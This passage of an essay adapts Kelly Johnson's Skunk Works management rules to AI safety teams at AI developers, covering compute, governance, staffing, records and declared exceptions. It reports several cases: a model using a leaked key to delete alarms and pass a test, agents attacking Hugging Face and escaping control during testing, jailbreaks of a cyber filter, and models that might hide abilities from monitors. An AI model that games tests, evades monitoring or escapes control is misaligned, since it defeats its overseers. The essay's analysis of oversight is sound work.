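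Rule 11 applies to an AI safety team as written if computing power is counted as money. Before training starts, a developer can set aside chips for testing the model and require a written decision, copied to the board, before anyone takes them back. Some of the chips will sit idle, but the team can reduce the waste by lending out those it isn't using, much as Johnson returned the $2 million he didn't need for the U-2.

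Rule 6 also applies to a safety team, but the surprise is more likely to be an unfinished test than an overspent budget. Suppose a team needs 100,000 hours of chip time over the ten weeks before a release, but after four weeks it has received only 20,000 because a product group had priority. A report on spending alone would show the team well under budget. A forecast to completion would show that it needs about 13,300 hours a week from now on and is getting 5,000. At that rate, it will have used half of the planned time by the release date. The forecast gives executives six weeks to find more chips, cut the tests openly or move the date.

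In some versions of rule 6, Johnson added that the books must not be ninety days late. If they were that late, a developer that releases a new model every few months might not learn about missing tests until after the release.

Lockheed's executives insisted on this kind of review for the F-117, and Rich disliked it. "Above all, no nasty surprises, Ben," one of them told him. Rich blamed the "corporate bean counters," but Johnson's rule required something similar. Executives are more likely to leave a manager alone if they trust that bad news will reach them early.

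Forecasting the cost to completion makes little sense for open-ended research. Nobody in 2023 could have estimated what it would cost to solve Superalignment's problem. A monthly review could still have compared the computing power OpenAI promised the team with the amount it delivered. If the board had received those two numbers every month, it would have known about the shortfall long before *Fortune* reported it.

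### Anthropic's delay and the power to stop

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The delay moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

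So a developer can stop voluntarily, even one whose shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier. It is less clear who inside Anthropic has the power to stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing "We recently decided," but the quoted passage names no person or body. The safety team may have asked for the delay, the board may have insisted on it, or Amodei may have chosen it himself. The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to stop, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about whether the safety team could have stopped them if they had been unwilling.

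Outsiders also disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reported that his group's model gave a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thought this was a slight underestimate.

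Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. He estimated that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Both measures apply long before a model goes on sale, so a safety team with power only over releases would have had no say in either.

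In August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest deployment models. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. To explain the slowdown, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had published that threshold in advance, so anyone could ask whether the safeguards for it were in place. That makes its reasons easier for outsiders to check than the "higher standard of safety" to which Amodei held Anthropic.

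Amodei does not want to leave the decision to companies, and proposed that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training runs. Lifland agreed that this would be better than trusting the developers. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's earlier comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Karpf argued that supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. Similarly, a safety manager's warning inside a company has little effect if executives can ignore it without consequences.

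### When the manager is wrong

Johnson wanted one person in charge because he thought committees designed dull airplanes. "Nothing very stupid will result, but nothing brilliant either," he wrote. That is a good argument for letting one person run a research program but a poor one for letting one person decide on a release, because the main aim of that decision is to avoid doing anything very stupid.

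A brilliant manager can also be badly wrong, as Johnson was about the F-117's radar calculations. Many Skunk Works veterans shared his doubts, and the more they knew about aerodynamics, the worse the design looked to them. Even after the test of the wooden model, Johnson told Rich not to spend the quarter he had won until he had seen the airplane fly.

Rich had taken over from Johnson only a few months before Overholser brought him the idea. A year earlier, Overholser would have had to persuade Johnson, who might never have paid for the wooden model. Rule 1 would have let Johnson kill the idea, but it also helped the F-117 by letting Rich back one mathematician against most of his senior engineers, which a committee of those engineers would have been unlikely to do.

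Rule 1 has a serious drawback for a safety team because if one manager controls everything, the board hears only that manager's opinion on safety. A researcher who thinks the manager has dismissed a real warning has nobody else to tell. Executives who want a quieter safety team can also get one by replacing that manager.

The best reply is that a developer can separate control of the work from control of the findings. It might divide the powers like this:

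| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Budget and computing power | The manager, within an amount fixed in advance |
| Hiring and assignments | The manager |
| Access to unreleased models | The manager, without needing consent from the people who trained the model |
| Choice of tests | The manager, apart from a small reserve that any team member can use |
| Findings | Their authors, who put them on record; the manager can add comments but cannot change or withhold them |
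| Delay of a release | The manager can start a hold, but neither the manager nor the chief executive can end it alone |

The separation can't be complete, because whoever chooses the tests also influences what there is to find. If Johnson had still been in charge in 1975, there might have been no radar measurements to suppress. A developer could therefore reserve, say, 5 percent of the team's computing power for team members to run checks that the manager considers pointless. Most of those checks probably will be pointless, but the wooden model shows how valuable a small test can be when the manager is wrong.

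California's Senate Bill 53 also offers some protection. Large developers must give employees who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a model can go from first test to release in less than a quarter, and most disagreements about a test result are too ordinary for a whistleblowing channel.

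Rule 1 therefore works for an AI safety team only if the manager does not control the findings. Otherwise, it would make a developer harder to check, because auditors and directors would see only what one person chose to show them.

### Chief executive or board committee

Johnson's reporting line put him close to the people who could give him engineers and floor space. The equivalent for a safety team is the chief executive, who can quickly get it more chips and usually understands the technology. But the chief executive also sets the release date and is responsible for revenue. A safety team may have to tell its boss that the product isn't ready, whereas Lockheed's executives wanted Johnson's airplanes to succeed as much as he did.

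A board committee has less at stake in any one release date, and the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, and the committee became independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, with the power to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that kept the committee under OpenAI's nonprofit parent and confirmed that it could halt a release.

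Directors work part-time, however, and depend on what others tell them. NASA headquarters was in a similar position when the Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent it an overly positive picture of the Mars missions. If a committee gets its briefings from the chief executive, it will mostly hear the chief executive's view. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by formally requiring regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) also ends with commentary from the Trust, which gives it a way to speak publicly.

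Altman's return in 2023 also showed that a board's formal powers can fail within days if employees side with the chief executive. A narrower power, such as the power to impose a three-week delay, might hold up better, because even employees who would quit over the loss of their chief executive are unlikely to quit over a delay that short.

A safety manager should probably report to the chief executive about the work and send the findings to the board committee at the same time and in the same words. Johnson would have disliked having two bosses, but the committee would not direct the research or approve the manager's spending. It would decide only whether to lift the hold placed on a release when the team found that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The committee would have to meet within a few days, so that a model that turned out to be safe did not have to wait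 for the next quarterly board meeting.

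## Restricted headcount and pay

An AI safety manager who followed Johnson's advice would hire very few people. Rule 3 in Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* restricts the number of people with "any connection with the project" in "an almost vicious manner," to between 10 and 25 percent of the number in "so-called normal systems." Good engineers on such a small team will never have many subordinates, so rule 14 requires the company to base their raises on something else.

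### How few people the Skunk Works used

Johnson picked 24 other engineers for the U-2, and the project's staff eventually grew to 81, according to Good Science Project. The 75 designers of the Blackbirds had a harder job, and Rich spent more than a year on just the system that controlled the air entering the engines. Apart from a few people he borrowed from Lockheed's main plant, he helped lead a staff of three, which he called "almost an empire" by Skunk Works standards.

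Johnson estimated that his projects used 10% to 25% of the normal number of people. By that estimate, a normal U-2 project would have had between 324 and 810 people instead of 81. The estimate is untested, since nobody built a U-2 in the normal way for comparison.

The headcounts also seem to leave out many people who did essential work. Pratt & Whitney modified the U-2's engine for high altitudes, Shell developed a fuel that wouldn't boil or freeze at those altitudes, and B.F. Goodrich made heat-resistant tires for another Skunk Works project. The Skunk Works could stay small partly because it gave some of its hardest problems to other companies.

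### Why a small team needs less paper

Rich's designers spent at least a third of their day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually upstairs in the design room. The specialists in weight, structures and flight testing sat two feet apart. A mechanic who saw that a part wouldn't work could tell the designer immediately, without having to write a memo.

Frank Heart ran a similar team at BBN, the research firm that built much of the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner. He believed in "small groups of people who all know all about the whole project." His programmers knew something about hardware, and his hardware engineers could program.

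Small groups can also rely more on direct conversation, because they contain far fewer pairs of people. A group of 81 has 3,240 possible pairs, while a group of 324, four times the size, has 52,326, or about sixteen times as many. The larger group has to replace most of those possible conversations with documents and meetings.

An AI safety team could benefit from this because a single danger can involve several specialties. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation and became a security breach, and the agents' reasoning about it was an alignment problem. Someone who knew evaluations, security and alignment would have had a better chance of seeing the danger early.

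OpenAI has organized much of this work by subject, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. Constantin wrote that no single team now has a complete view of these risks. OpenAI replied that all of these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That may be enough, but it relies mostly on one person to connect the subjects, while dozens of people could do so in Johnson's arrangement.

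### Everyone with "any connection"

Rule 3 applies to inspectors and the customer's people as well as the contractor's own staff. The customer's people never numbered more than six on the U-2 and SR-71 programs. Johnson counted both groups because every visitor asks questions that an engineer has to stop and answer.

For an AI developer, the same wording would cover outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover an on-site workplace and discussions with employees. If each of the four organizations sent two people to work with a safety team of twelve, the number of people connected with the project would rise to twenty. A manager who took rule 3 literally would remove those eight assessors first.

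Using rule 3 to exclude outside evaluators would be a mistake even from Johnson's point of view. An evaluator with special expertise solves a problem that the small team can't solve alone, as Pratt & Whitney did for the U-2. Unlike an engine supplier, the evaluator also checks the team's conclusions. Applied as written, rule 3 would weaken external oversight even if nobody thought oversight was bad.

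Evaluators do take up time. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 950 hours in all. Anthropic's work included finding the data, answering questions and deciding what to redact.

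### How large safety teams are

Reliable figures for the size of safety teams in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and any figure depends on who counts as a member. In November, Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees, which suggests that a large developer can put many people on safety when its chief executive wants to. But those employees went to several projects, so the number isn't the size of any one team.

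In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, plans for far fewer people. He imagines a careless company where only ten employees are really concerned about misalignment, and he sometimes assumes they get 3 percent of the company's computing budget. One commenter noted that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would suggest 1 percent, and another thought 0.3 percent was more likely. These figures are assumptions for a pessimistic scenario, not evidence about any real company.

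Rule 3 sets headcount as a percentage of a normal project's, which doesn't suit a small safety team. Johnson was cutting projects he considered bloated, as when he removed most of the inspectors from the Agena-D. A safety team that already has only 1 percent of the researchers is unlikely to be bloated. Applied to Shlegeris's ten people, the rule would leave between one and two and a half.

### An invented team of twelve

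This invented example shows what a cut on Johnson's scale could do. A safety team has twelve people who each work 1,800 hours a year, for a total of 21,600. The developer releases ten models or major updates a year. The team tests each one in eight risk areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and each area takes 160 hours, so testing takes 12,800 hours a year.

Three outside evaluators also examine every release, and the team spends 100 hours per release helping each one, or 3,000 hours a year. The total is 15,800 hours, which leaves 5,800 for doing research, building safeguards and fixing whatever goes wrong.

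At a quarter of its size, the team has three people and 5,400 hours. It has to drop about two-thirds of the 15,800 hours of work, and it has no time at all for research. Its choices look like this:

| What three people do | Testing hours per release | What those hours cover |
|---|---|---|
| Keep helping all three evaluators | 240 | One and a half risk areas in full, or 30 hours on each of the eight |
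| Stop helping evaluators | 540 | Just over three risk areas in full, or about 68 hours on each of the eight |

The team would probably cut its help for outside evaluators first. Executives need the team's own results to approve a release, but they can usually approve one without an outsider's report. Nobody inside the company would miss the evaluators right away, and the team could honestly say it was too busy. It would then cut tests for dangers that no model has yet shown, because skipping them rarely causes trouble in the same year.

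At 10 percent, the team has 2,160 hours, which isn't enough to help the evaluators even if it does no testing of its own.

Johnson would have objected to the 160 hours and asked, with good reason, why a small update needs the same tests as a new model. If only three of the ten releases are new models, the team can test those three in full, spend 160 hours in total on each of the other seven, and help evaluators only with the new models. The work then comes to 5,860 hours, close to what three people can do.

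But this saving depends on knowing beforehand which updates are minor. It also leaves no spare staff time for illness, research or a surprising result. A developer should ask Johnson's question and cut the tests that don't help, then hire enough people to run the rest. If the developer starts from a percentage instead, the team has to drop tests to meet it, whether or not those tests are useful.

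### What AI agents change

AI agents might let three people do the work of twelve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), describes how much OpenAI's researchers now delegate to agents. Between March and October, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher.

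Part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Safety testing includes both routine monitoring and difficult new engineering, so no single success rate will describe it well.

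Still, the 46 percent figure allows a rough estimate. If agents attempt all 12,800 hours of testing in the invented example and succeed at 46 percent of it, people have to do the other 6,912 hours. Adding 3,000 hours for the evaluators brings the total to 9,912. That is far too much for three people, but six can manage it because they have 10,800 hours. If checking the agents' work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the total rises to 11,192 hours, slightly more than six people can do.

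Checking may take longer than that. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop," and the company's mathematical work shows how errors can go unnoticed. It released a set of results from an internal model on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find a sign error by reading the argument, but when an agent overlooks a dangerous ability, there may be nothing to check except a reassuring test result.

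Another difficulty is that a safety team's best agents may run on the model the team is testing or on a close relative. If that model has learned to hide something, it is a poor choice for doing the testing.

Agents also help the people who build models. According to Lorica, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Faster research could mean more releases to test. Without help from agents, the hypothetical team of twelve would run out of hours at the fourteenth release of the year.

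OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the headcount, which is less than the 75 to 90 percent cut in rule 3.

### Departures and shared blind spots

Small teams are fragile when each person is the only one who can do a particular job. Suppose every specialist has a 15 percent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. With one specialist in each of eight risk areas, the chance that at least one area loses its only expert is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73 percent. With two in each area, the chance that at least one area loses both falls to about 17 percent.

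But people tend to leave for the same reasons, as both leaders of Superalignment may have done, so a second specialist offers somewhat less protection than this suggests.

Johnson's mechanism helps when someone leaves, because colleagues who know the whole project can keep it going for a while. But knowing what the team's virologist is working on doesn't give them the expertise to do that work. A departure also does more damage if the team has relied on conversation and written little down.

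Shared blind spots are harder to fix. For the XP-80, Johnson chose engineers he had already worked with and trusted, which is a quick way to assemble a good team but can also produce one whose members think alike. The Skunk Works had some protection against this because its senior mechanics knew things about building airplanes that the designers didn't and were, in Rich's words, "not shy about confronting a designer." A safety team of twelve people with similar training may have nobody who knows different things and will challenge the others.

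More employees won't necessarily help, because they may all make the same assumption. An evaluator who uses different methods is more likely to notice that assumption, which is the strongest reason to exclude evaluators from rule 3's headcount limit.

The rule is still useful on that condition. A developer should use it to limit the number of people whose agreement the team needs before it can act, such as product managers and reviewers who comment without doing any of the work. For research and building safeguards, the developer should prefer a few excellent people to a large department. For testing before release, it should base the team's size on the amount of work, with at least two people able to handle each serious risk.

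### Pay without subordinates

Rule 14 applies to an AI safety team almost as written. Johnson told Rich that managers at Lockheed's main plant got raises for supervising more people, whereas "I give raises to the guy who supervises least." He reasoned that this person was doing more and taking more responsibility. Without rule 14, a manager who kept the team small, as rule 3 requires, would give up income.

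The rule matters even more for specialists, because an expert in biological weapons or interpretability may be one of very few people who can do a certain test well. If the developer can raise that person's pay only by giving them people to manage, it pays more and gets less testing. If two specialists on the invented team each spent half their time managing others, the team would lose 1,800 hours of specialist work a year, more than the 1,280 hours it takes to test one release in all eight areas.

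The rule doesn't define good performance. Johnson could see whether an engineer's part worked, but a safety specialist who reports no danger may have tested thoroughly or carelessly. Bonuses for finding dangers would encourage specialists to exaggerate them. Bonuses for on-time releases or pay in company shares would encourage specialists to stay silent, because a warning that delays a product could cost them money.

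A developer could instead reward tests that other people can repeat. It could also train a model with a hidden flaw, give it to the team without saying what is wrong, and see who finds the flaw. A specialist who regularly finds such flaws deserves a raise, even if the real models turn out to be safe.

AI agents create a new form of the empire-building that Johnson disliked. For more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, and some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day. As The Rundown AI points out, running time measures activity and is little evidence of quality. Under rule 14, pay does not depend on the number of people supervised, so a developer that follows it should also ignore the number of agents a specialist runs when setting pay.

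## Records, reports and declared exceptions

A small team that settles things by talking leaves few records for people who weren't there. Three of Johnson's rules deal with what the team should write down. Rule 4 calls for simple drawings that are easy to change, and rule 5 for few reports but thorough records. Rule 10 calls for early agreement on specifications, with a list of the standards the aircraft will not meet and the reasons.

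### Records and reports

A team keeps a record so that someone can reconstruct the work later, and writes a report for a particular reader, such as a board or a regulator. The record of one test of an AI model would include the model's version, the questions, every answer, the scoring instructions and the name of the person who ran the test. The report might be a single sentence: the model scored 31 percent, and the threshold is 50.

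A report has to leave things out, because no director wants to read 10,000 answers. But the reader can't tell from the report alone whether the writer left out the right things or described the rest accurately.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains a harmless example. A system card is a public account of a model's tests and safeguards, and OpenAI published this one with a coding model on February 5. In one set of tests, models attacked simulated computer networks. OpenAI writes that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved a scenario named Leaked Token, but the table shows that model failing and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeding. The older model's overall pass rate of 60 percent, or nine scenarios out of fifteen, matches the table, so the sentence is probably wrong. Somebody with the test logs could quickly check. If the text and the table had the same mistake, nobody without the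 logs would have noticed it.

Rule 5 therefore doesn't harm external oversight if outsiders can read the records, because they can then write their own reports. If the team writes few reports and closes its records, outsiders have little to check. A developer that publishes a lot but keeps its records closed may look open, but outsiders still have to rely on its summaries.

By California's account, the state asked OpenAI for records and received reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had subpoenaed details, and according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to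 people outside the company. These allegations come from only one side of the case.

A team has to record events as they happen. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of it. RAND's researchers had the same problem with Global Hawk.

Thorough records have drawbacks. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more material than they could read. Courts can also demand records, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer that people discuss awkward results aloud. Johnson's practice suggests part of an answer. *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*, a discussion on an aviation forum, quotes Rich's recollection that Johnson allowed mistakes but wanted to hear about them immediately, with a recommendation for fixing them. People will write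 down their mistakes if their managers react that way.

Software can log most of a safety team's tests automatically, so people need to write only what it can't capture, mainly why they changed something and who disagreed. This makes rule 5 a good fit for an AI safety team, as long as outside evaluators and auditors can read the records.

### Changing a test and changing a threshold

A mechanic in an aircraft shop works from a drawing. If a part doesn't fit, the designer has to change the drawing and get the new one to the shop quickly. Rich's version of rule 4 adds that the purpose is to recover the schedule after a failure. Even a simple drawing system has to prevent two mechanics from working from different versions of the same drawing.

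Programmers handle the same problem with version control, software that saves every version of a file and records who changed it, when and why. A safety team can use it for evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The team should then record the version numbers of the model, the test and any safeguard involved with every result.

The system card shows why those numbers matter. Before the release, OpenAI had people spend 1,375 hours trying to defeat the filter meant to block dangerous cyber requests. They found six "universal jailbreaks," techniques that beat the filter on all six sample requests. During the testing, OpenAI reconfigured the filter a few times and ran it with earlier models, and afterward it revised its policy on which content was too risky. OpenAI disclosed all of this, but a reader can't tell how many of the six techniques still worked on the day the model came out.

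Tests sometimes have to change after a result, too. In another network scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to retrieve a hidden item without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed in a log, used it to delete the alarms, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed, and the table shows that later result.

OpenAI called the trick "realistic but unintended." Arguably, the first result was the better measure of danger, since a real attacker doesn't care which route the designer intended. With that result, the model would have passed 13 of 15 scenarios instead of 12. The repair made no difference, because OpenAI applied its safeguards for High cyber capability anyway. With a model closer to the High threshold, the same kind of repair could determine whether those safeguards apply.

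Changing the threshold or the scoring method after a result is more dangerous, even when there is a reasonable argument for it, as in the example of the two rival teams. Suppose there are five defensible scoring methods, and a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of looking safe under each. If the methods' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would make the model look safe would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because every method scores the same answers and so their errors will overlap, but it is still higher than the 20 percent a team faces if it chooses its method beforehand.

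Rule 4 applies as written to safeguards and to tests under development, as long as the team keeps the old versions. Thresholds and scoring methods need a stricter rule. The team should set them before it sees the first result, and if it later loosens them, the change should apply only to the next model. If a test is broken, the team can repair it at once and publish the results from both versions.

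### Specifications and an invented exception

Lockheed Martin says that after the XP-80, the Skunk Works commonly started work on a handshake. A project without a contract needs some other document that both parties have agreed to, which helps explain why rule 10 requires the specifications to be settled so early.

The second half of the rule covers a list of the important military standards that, in Lockheed Martin's wording, "will not knowingly be complied with." Most of the fourteen rules use the word "must," but this list is only "highly recommended." Before anyone built the aircraft, the customer could read the list, object to an item, or decline to pay.

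An AI developer could attach the same kind of list to a release. Here is an invented exception, which the developer writes on March 4, 2027, twelve days before a model comes out:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | Before release, two outside evaluators each spend 80 hours trying to defeat the final version of the cyberattack filter. |
| Departure | Only one evaluator will finish by the release on March 16. The other will have done about 30 hours. |
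| Reason | On March 2 an evaluator found a serious flaw. The repair produced a new version of the filter, so both evaluators had to start again, and only one has enough staff to finish in time. |
| Substitute measure | Until the second evaluator finishes, only 500 vetted security companies can use the model's advanced cyber functions. Other customers' requests for them go to the previous model. |
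| Person responsible | Ruth Hallam, head of safeguards testing |
| Expiry date | April 13, 2027. If the second evaluator has not finished by then, the developer switches the functions off for everyone. |

An auditor can check almost every line of this. The flaw and the repair should appear in the filter's version history, and an unvetted customer can test whether the restriction works. On April 14, anyone can ask Hallam whether the evaluator finished. If the developer had instead written that it would "continue to test the filter after release," the statement would have been true, but an auditor would have had nothing to check.

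The substitute measure burdens the developer, since most customers have to wait four weeks for functions they may want. Without that burden, an exception would be little more than an announcement that the developer had decided to skip a test.

### What developers have to publish

The laws that require AI developers to publish safety documents are new, and some are not yet in force. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York and Illinois are the other states that have passed such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that day, and the state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

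New York's legislature repealed the first version of its law, and the publication rules in the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), follow California's almost word for word. New York requires slightly more detail in the safety framework. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds and safeguards, whereas in California it describes how it "approaches" them.

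The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer can show that it meets those duties by signing the Code of Practice or in some other way.

| Source of the duty | What the developer produces | How it must treat departures from its own standards |
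|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | A public safety framework, and a public transparency report no later than each release | It publishes a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework. |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same two documents | The same |
| EU Code, for signatories | A framework and a model report, both for the EU's AI Office | It keeps a changelog with reasons, and at least every 12 months it assesses any failures to follow the framework. |
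| System card | A public account of one model, which both states accept in place of a separate transparency report | It decides for itself, if it avoids misleading statements. |

Johnson would have liked that a single system card can satisfy both state laws, which saves a small team from writing the same report twice.

None of these documents fully matches rule 10. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the relevant part of SB 53, requires a transparency report that summarizes the developer's risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the "other steps taken" to fulfill the framework. Under rule 10, the report would also list the steps that the developer did not take.

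The timing also differs. Johnson wanted the customer to know about a departure before signing anything. A developer that loosens its framework on March 1 and releases a model on March 2 has until March 31 to publish the new framework and explain the change, so for four weeks the public could be using the model while reading the old promises.

The EU Code comes closest to rule 10, because a signatory has to assess "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence." But that assessment is retrospective and sometimes covers a whole year. The clause giving the AI Office unredacted access within five business days covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment.

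The state laws also protect reports better than records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted passages for five years, but these sections of the laws set no similar period for the test logs the document is based on. What regulators can demand to see falls under rule 13.

### The case for and against rule 10

Rule 10 probably helps external oversight the most of the fourteen. Many of the others reduce what outsiders see or do, whereas this one gives them a list of missed standards to look into. The list takes the safety team about a page of writing. If an evaluator finds a missed standard that isn't on it, either the developer hid it or the developer didn't know, and a regulator would want to hear about both.

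The military wrote the standards that Johnson's aircraft did not meet, while AI developers mostly write their own. A developer can therefore avoid declaring any exceptions by writing standards too vague to violate. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project complains that companies are writing the standards they are graded against, and judges those standards largely inadequate. The first half of rule 10 matters here because it required Johnson to agree on the specifications with someone else.

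A developer doesn't need any customer to accept its exceptions, and the public can only read the list. The board committee that lifts a hold on a release could partly fill the customer's role by accepting or rejecting each exception in advance.

Declaring an exception could also create a legal problem, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and a signed statement that it will miss one of the framework's standards could look like an admission of a violation. A cautious lawyer would rather weaken the standard or read it as ambiguous. A developer could avoid this by including a procedure for exceptions in the framework, with required substitutes and expiry dates. A properly declared exception would then comply with the framework, much as Johnson's exceptions were part of the agreed specification. Courts haven't tested such a procedure, and a regulator would be right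 to object if the exceptions began to outnumber the standards.

The word "knowingly" also limits the rule. Nobody at Lockheed Martin would have listed the mix-up of English and metric units on Mars Climate Orbiter, because the people involved didn't know about it. Declared exceptions help with shortcuts a team has chosen to take, but only tests and inspections will find the mistakes it hasn't noticed.

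A public list of missing safeguards could help attackers. The developer can publish a shortened version and give the full one to its auditor. The state laws already allow this if the developer describes what it removed and why.

These objections are good reasons to demand specific standards and an outside reader, but they don't justify a developer keeping quiet about the standards it misses. Rule 10 transfers to an AI developer, provided someone other than the executives who want the release can reject an exception.

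### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, lists the safeguards such a model needs. One of them protects against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely within the company, and is supposed to catch a model that deceives people or hides its abilities.

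In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it checked the model's internal work only after the fact. It wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. In a note a few paragraphs later, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model did.

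The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which was less than six weeks old. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

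OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it conceded that the wording could give readers the other impression, so in January an outsider could not tell which standard it was applying. The new condition was also hard to check. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and its spokesperson pointed to the judgment of the company's own experts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had noted that autonomy was only a "research category" in the framework, a risk that OpenAI was still learning to assess.

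The disclosure partly met rule 10. OpenAI identified the standard, described the weakness in its monitoring and gave a reason for going ahead. But it published this on release day, although the safeguard concerned internal use, which starts before release. It also didn't name anyone responsible for fixing the monitoring or set a date, and promised only to clarify the wording in "future versions."

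OpenAI could have written in January that its framework seemed to require a safeguard the company didn't have, that it read the requirement more narrowly, and that it would review that reading within three months of the release. Critics could then have objected before the model came out. The review would have been due in early May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better monitoring might not have stopped that attack, which came from experimental models in a test environment, but Fortune (2026) reported afterward that experts were questioning the same safeguard again. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

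OpenAI deserves some credit for describing the weakness in its monitoring, which its critics could not have cited otherwise. A developer with a vaguer system card might have avoided the whole dispute. If regulators want developers to declare exceptions, they should treat a gap that a developer announces in advance more leniently than one they have to discover.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

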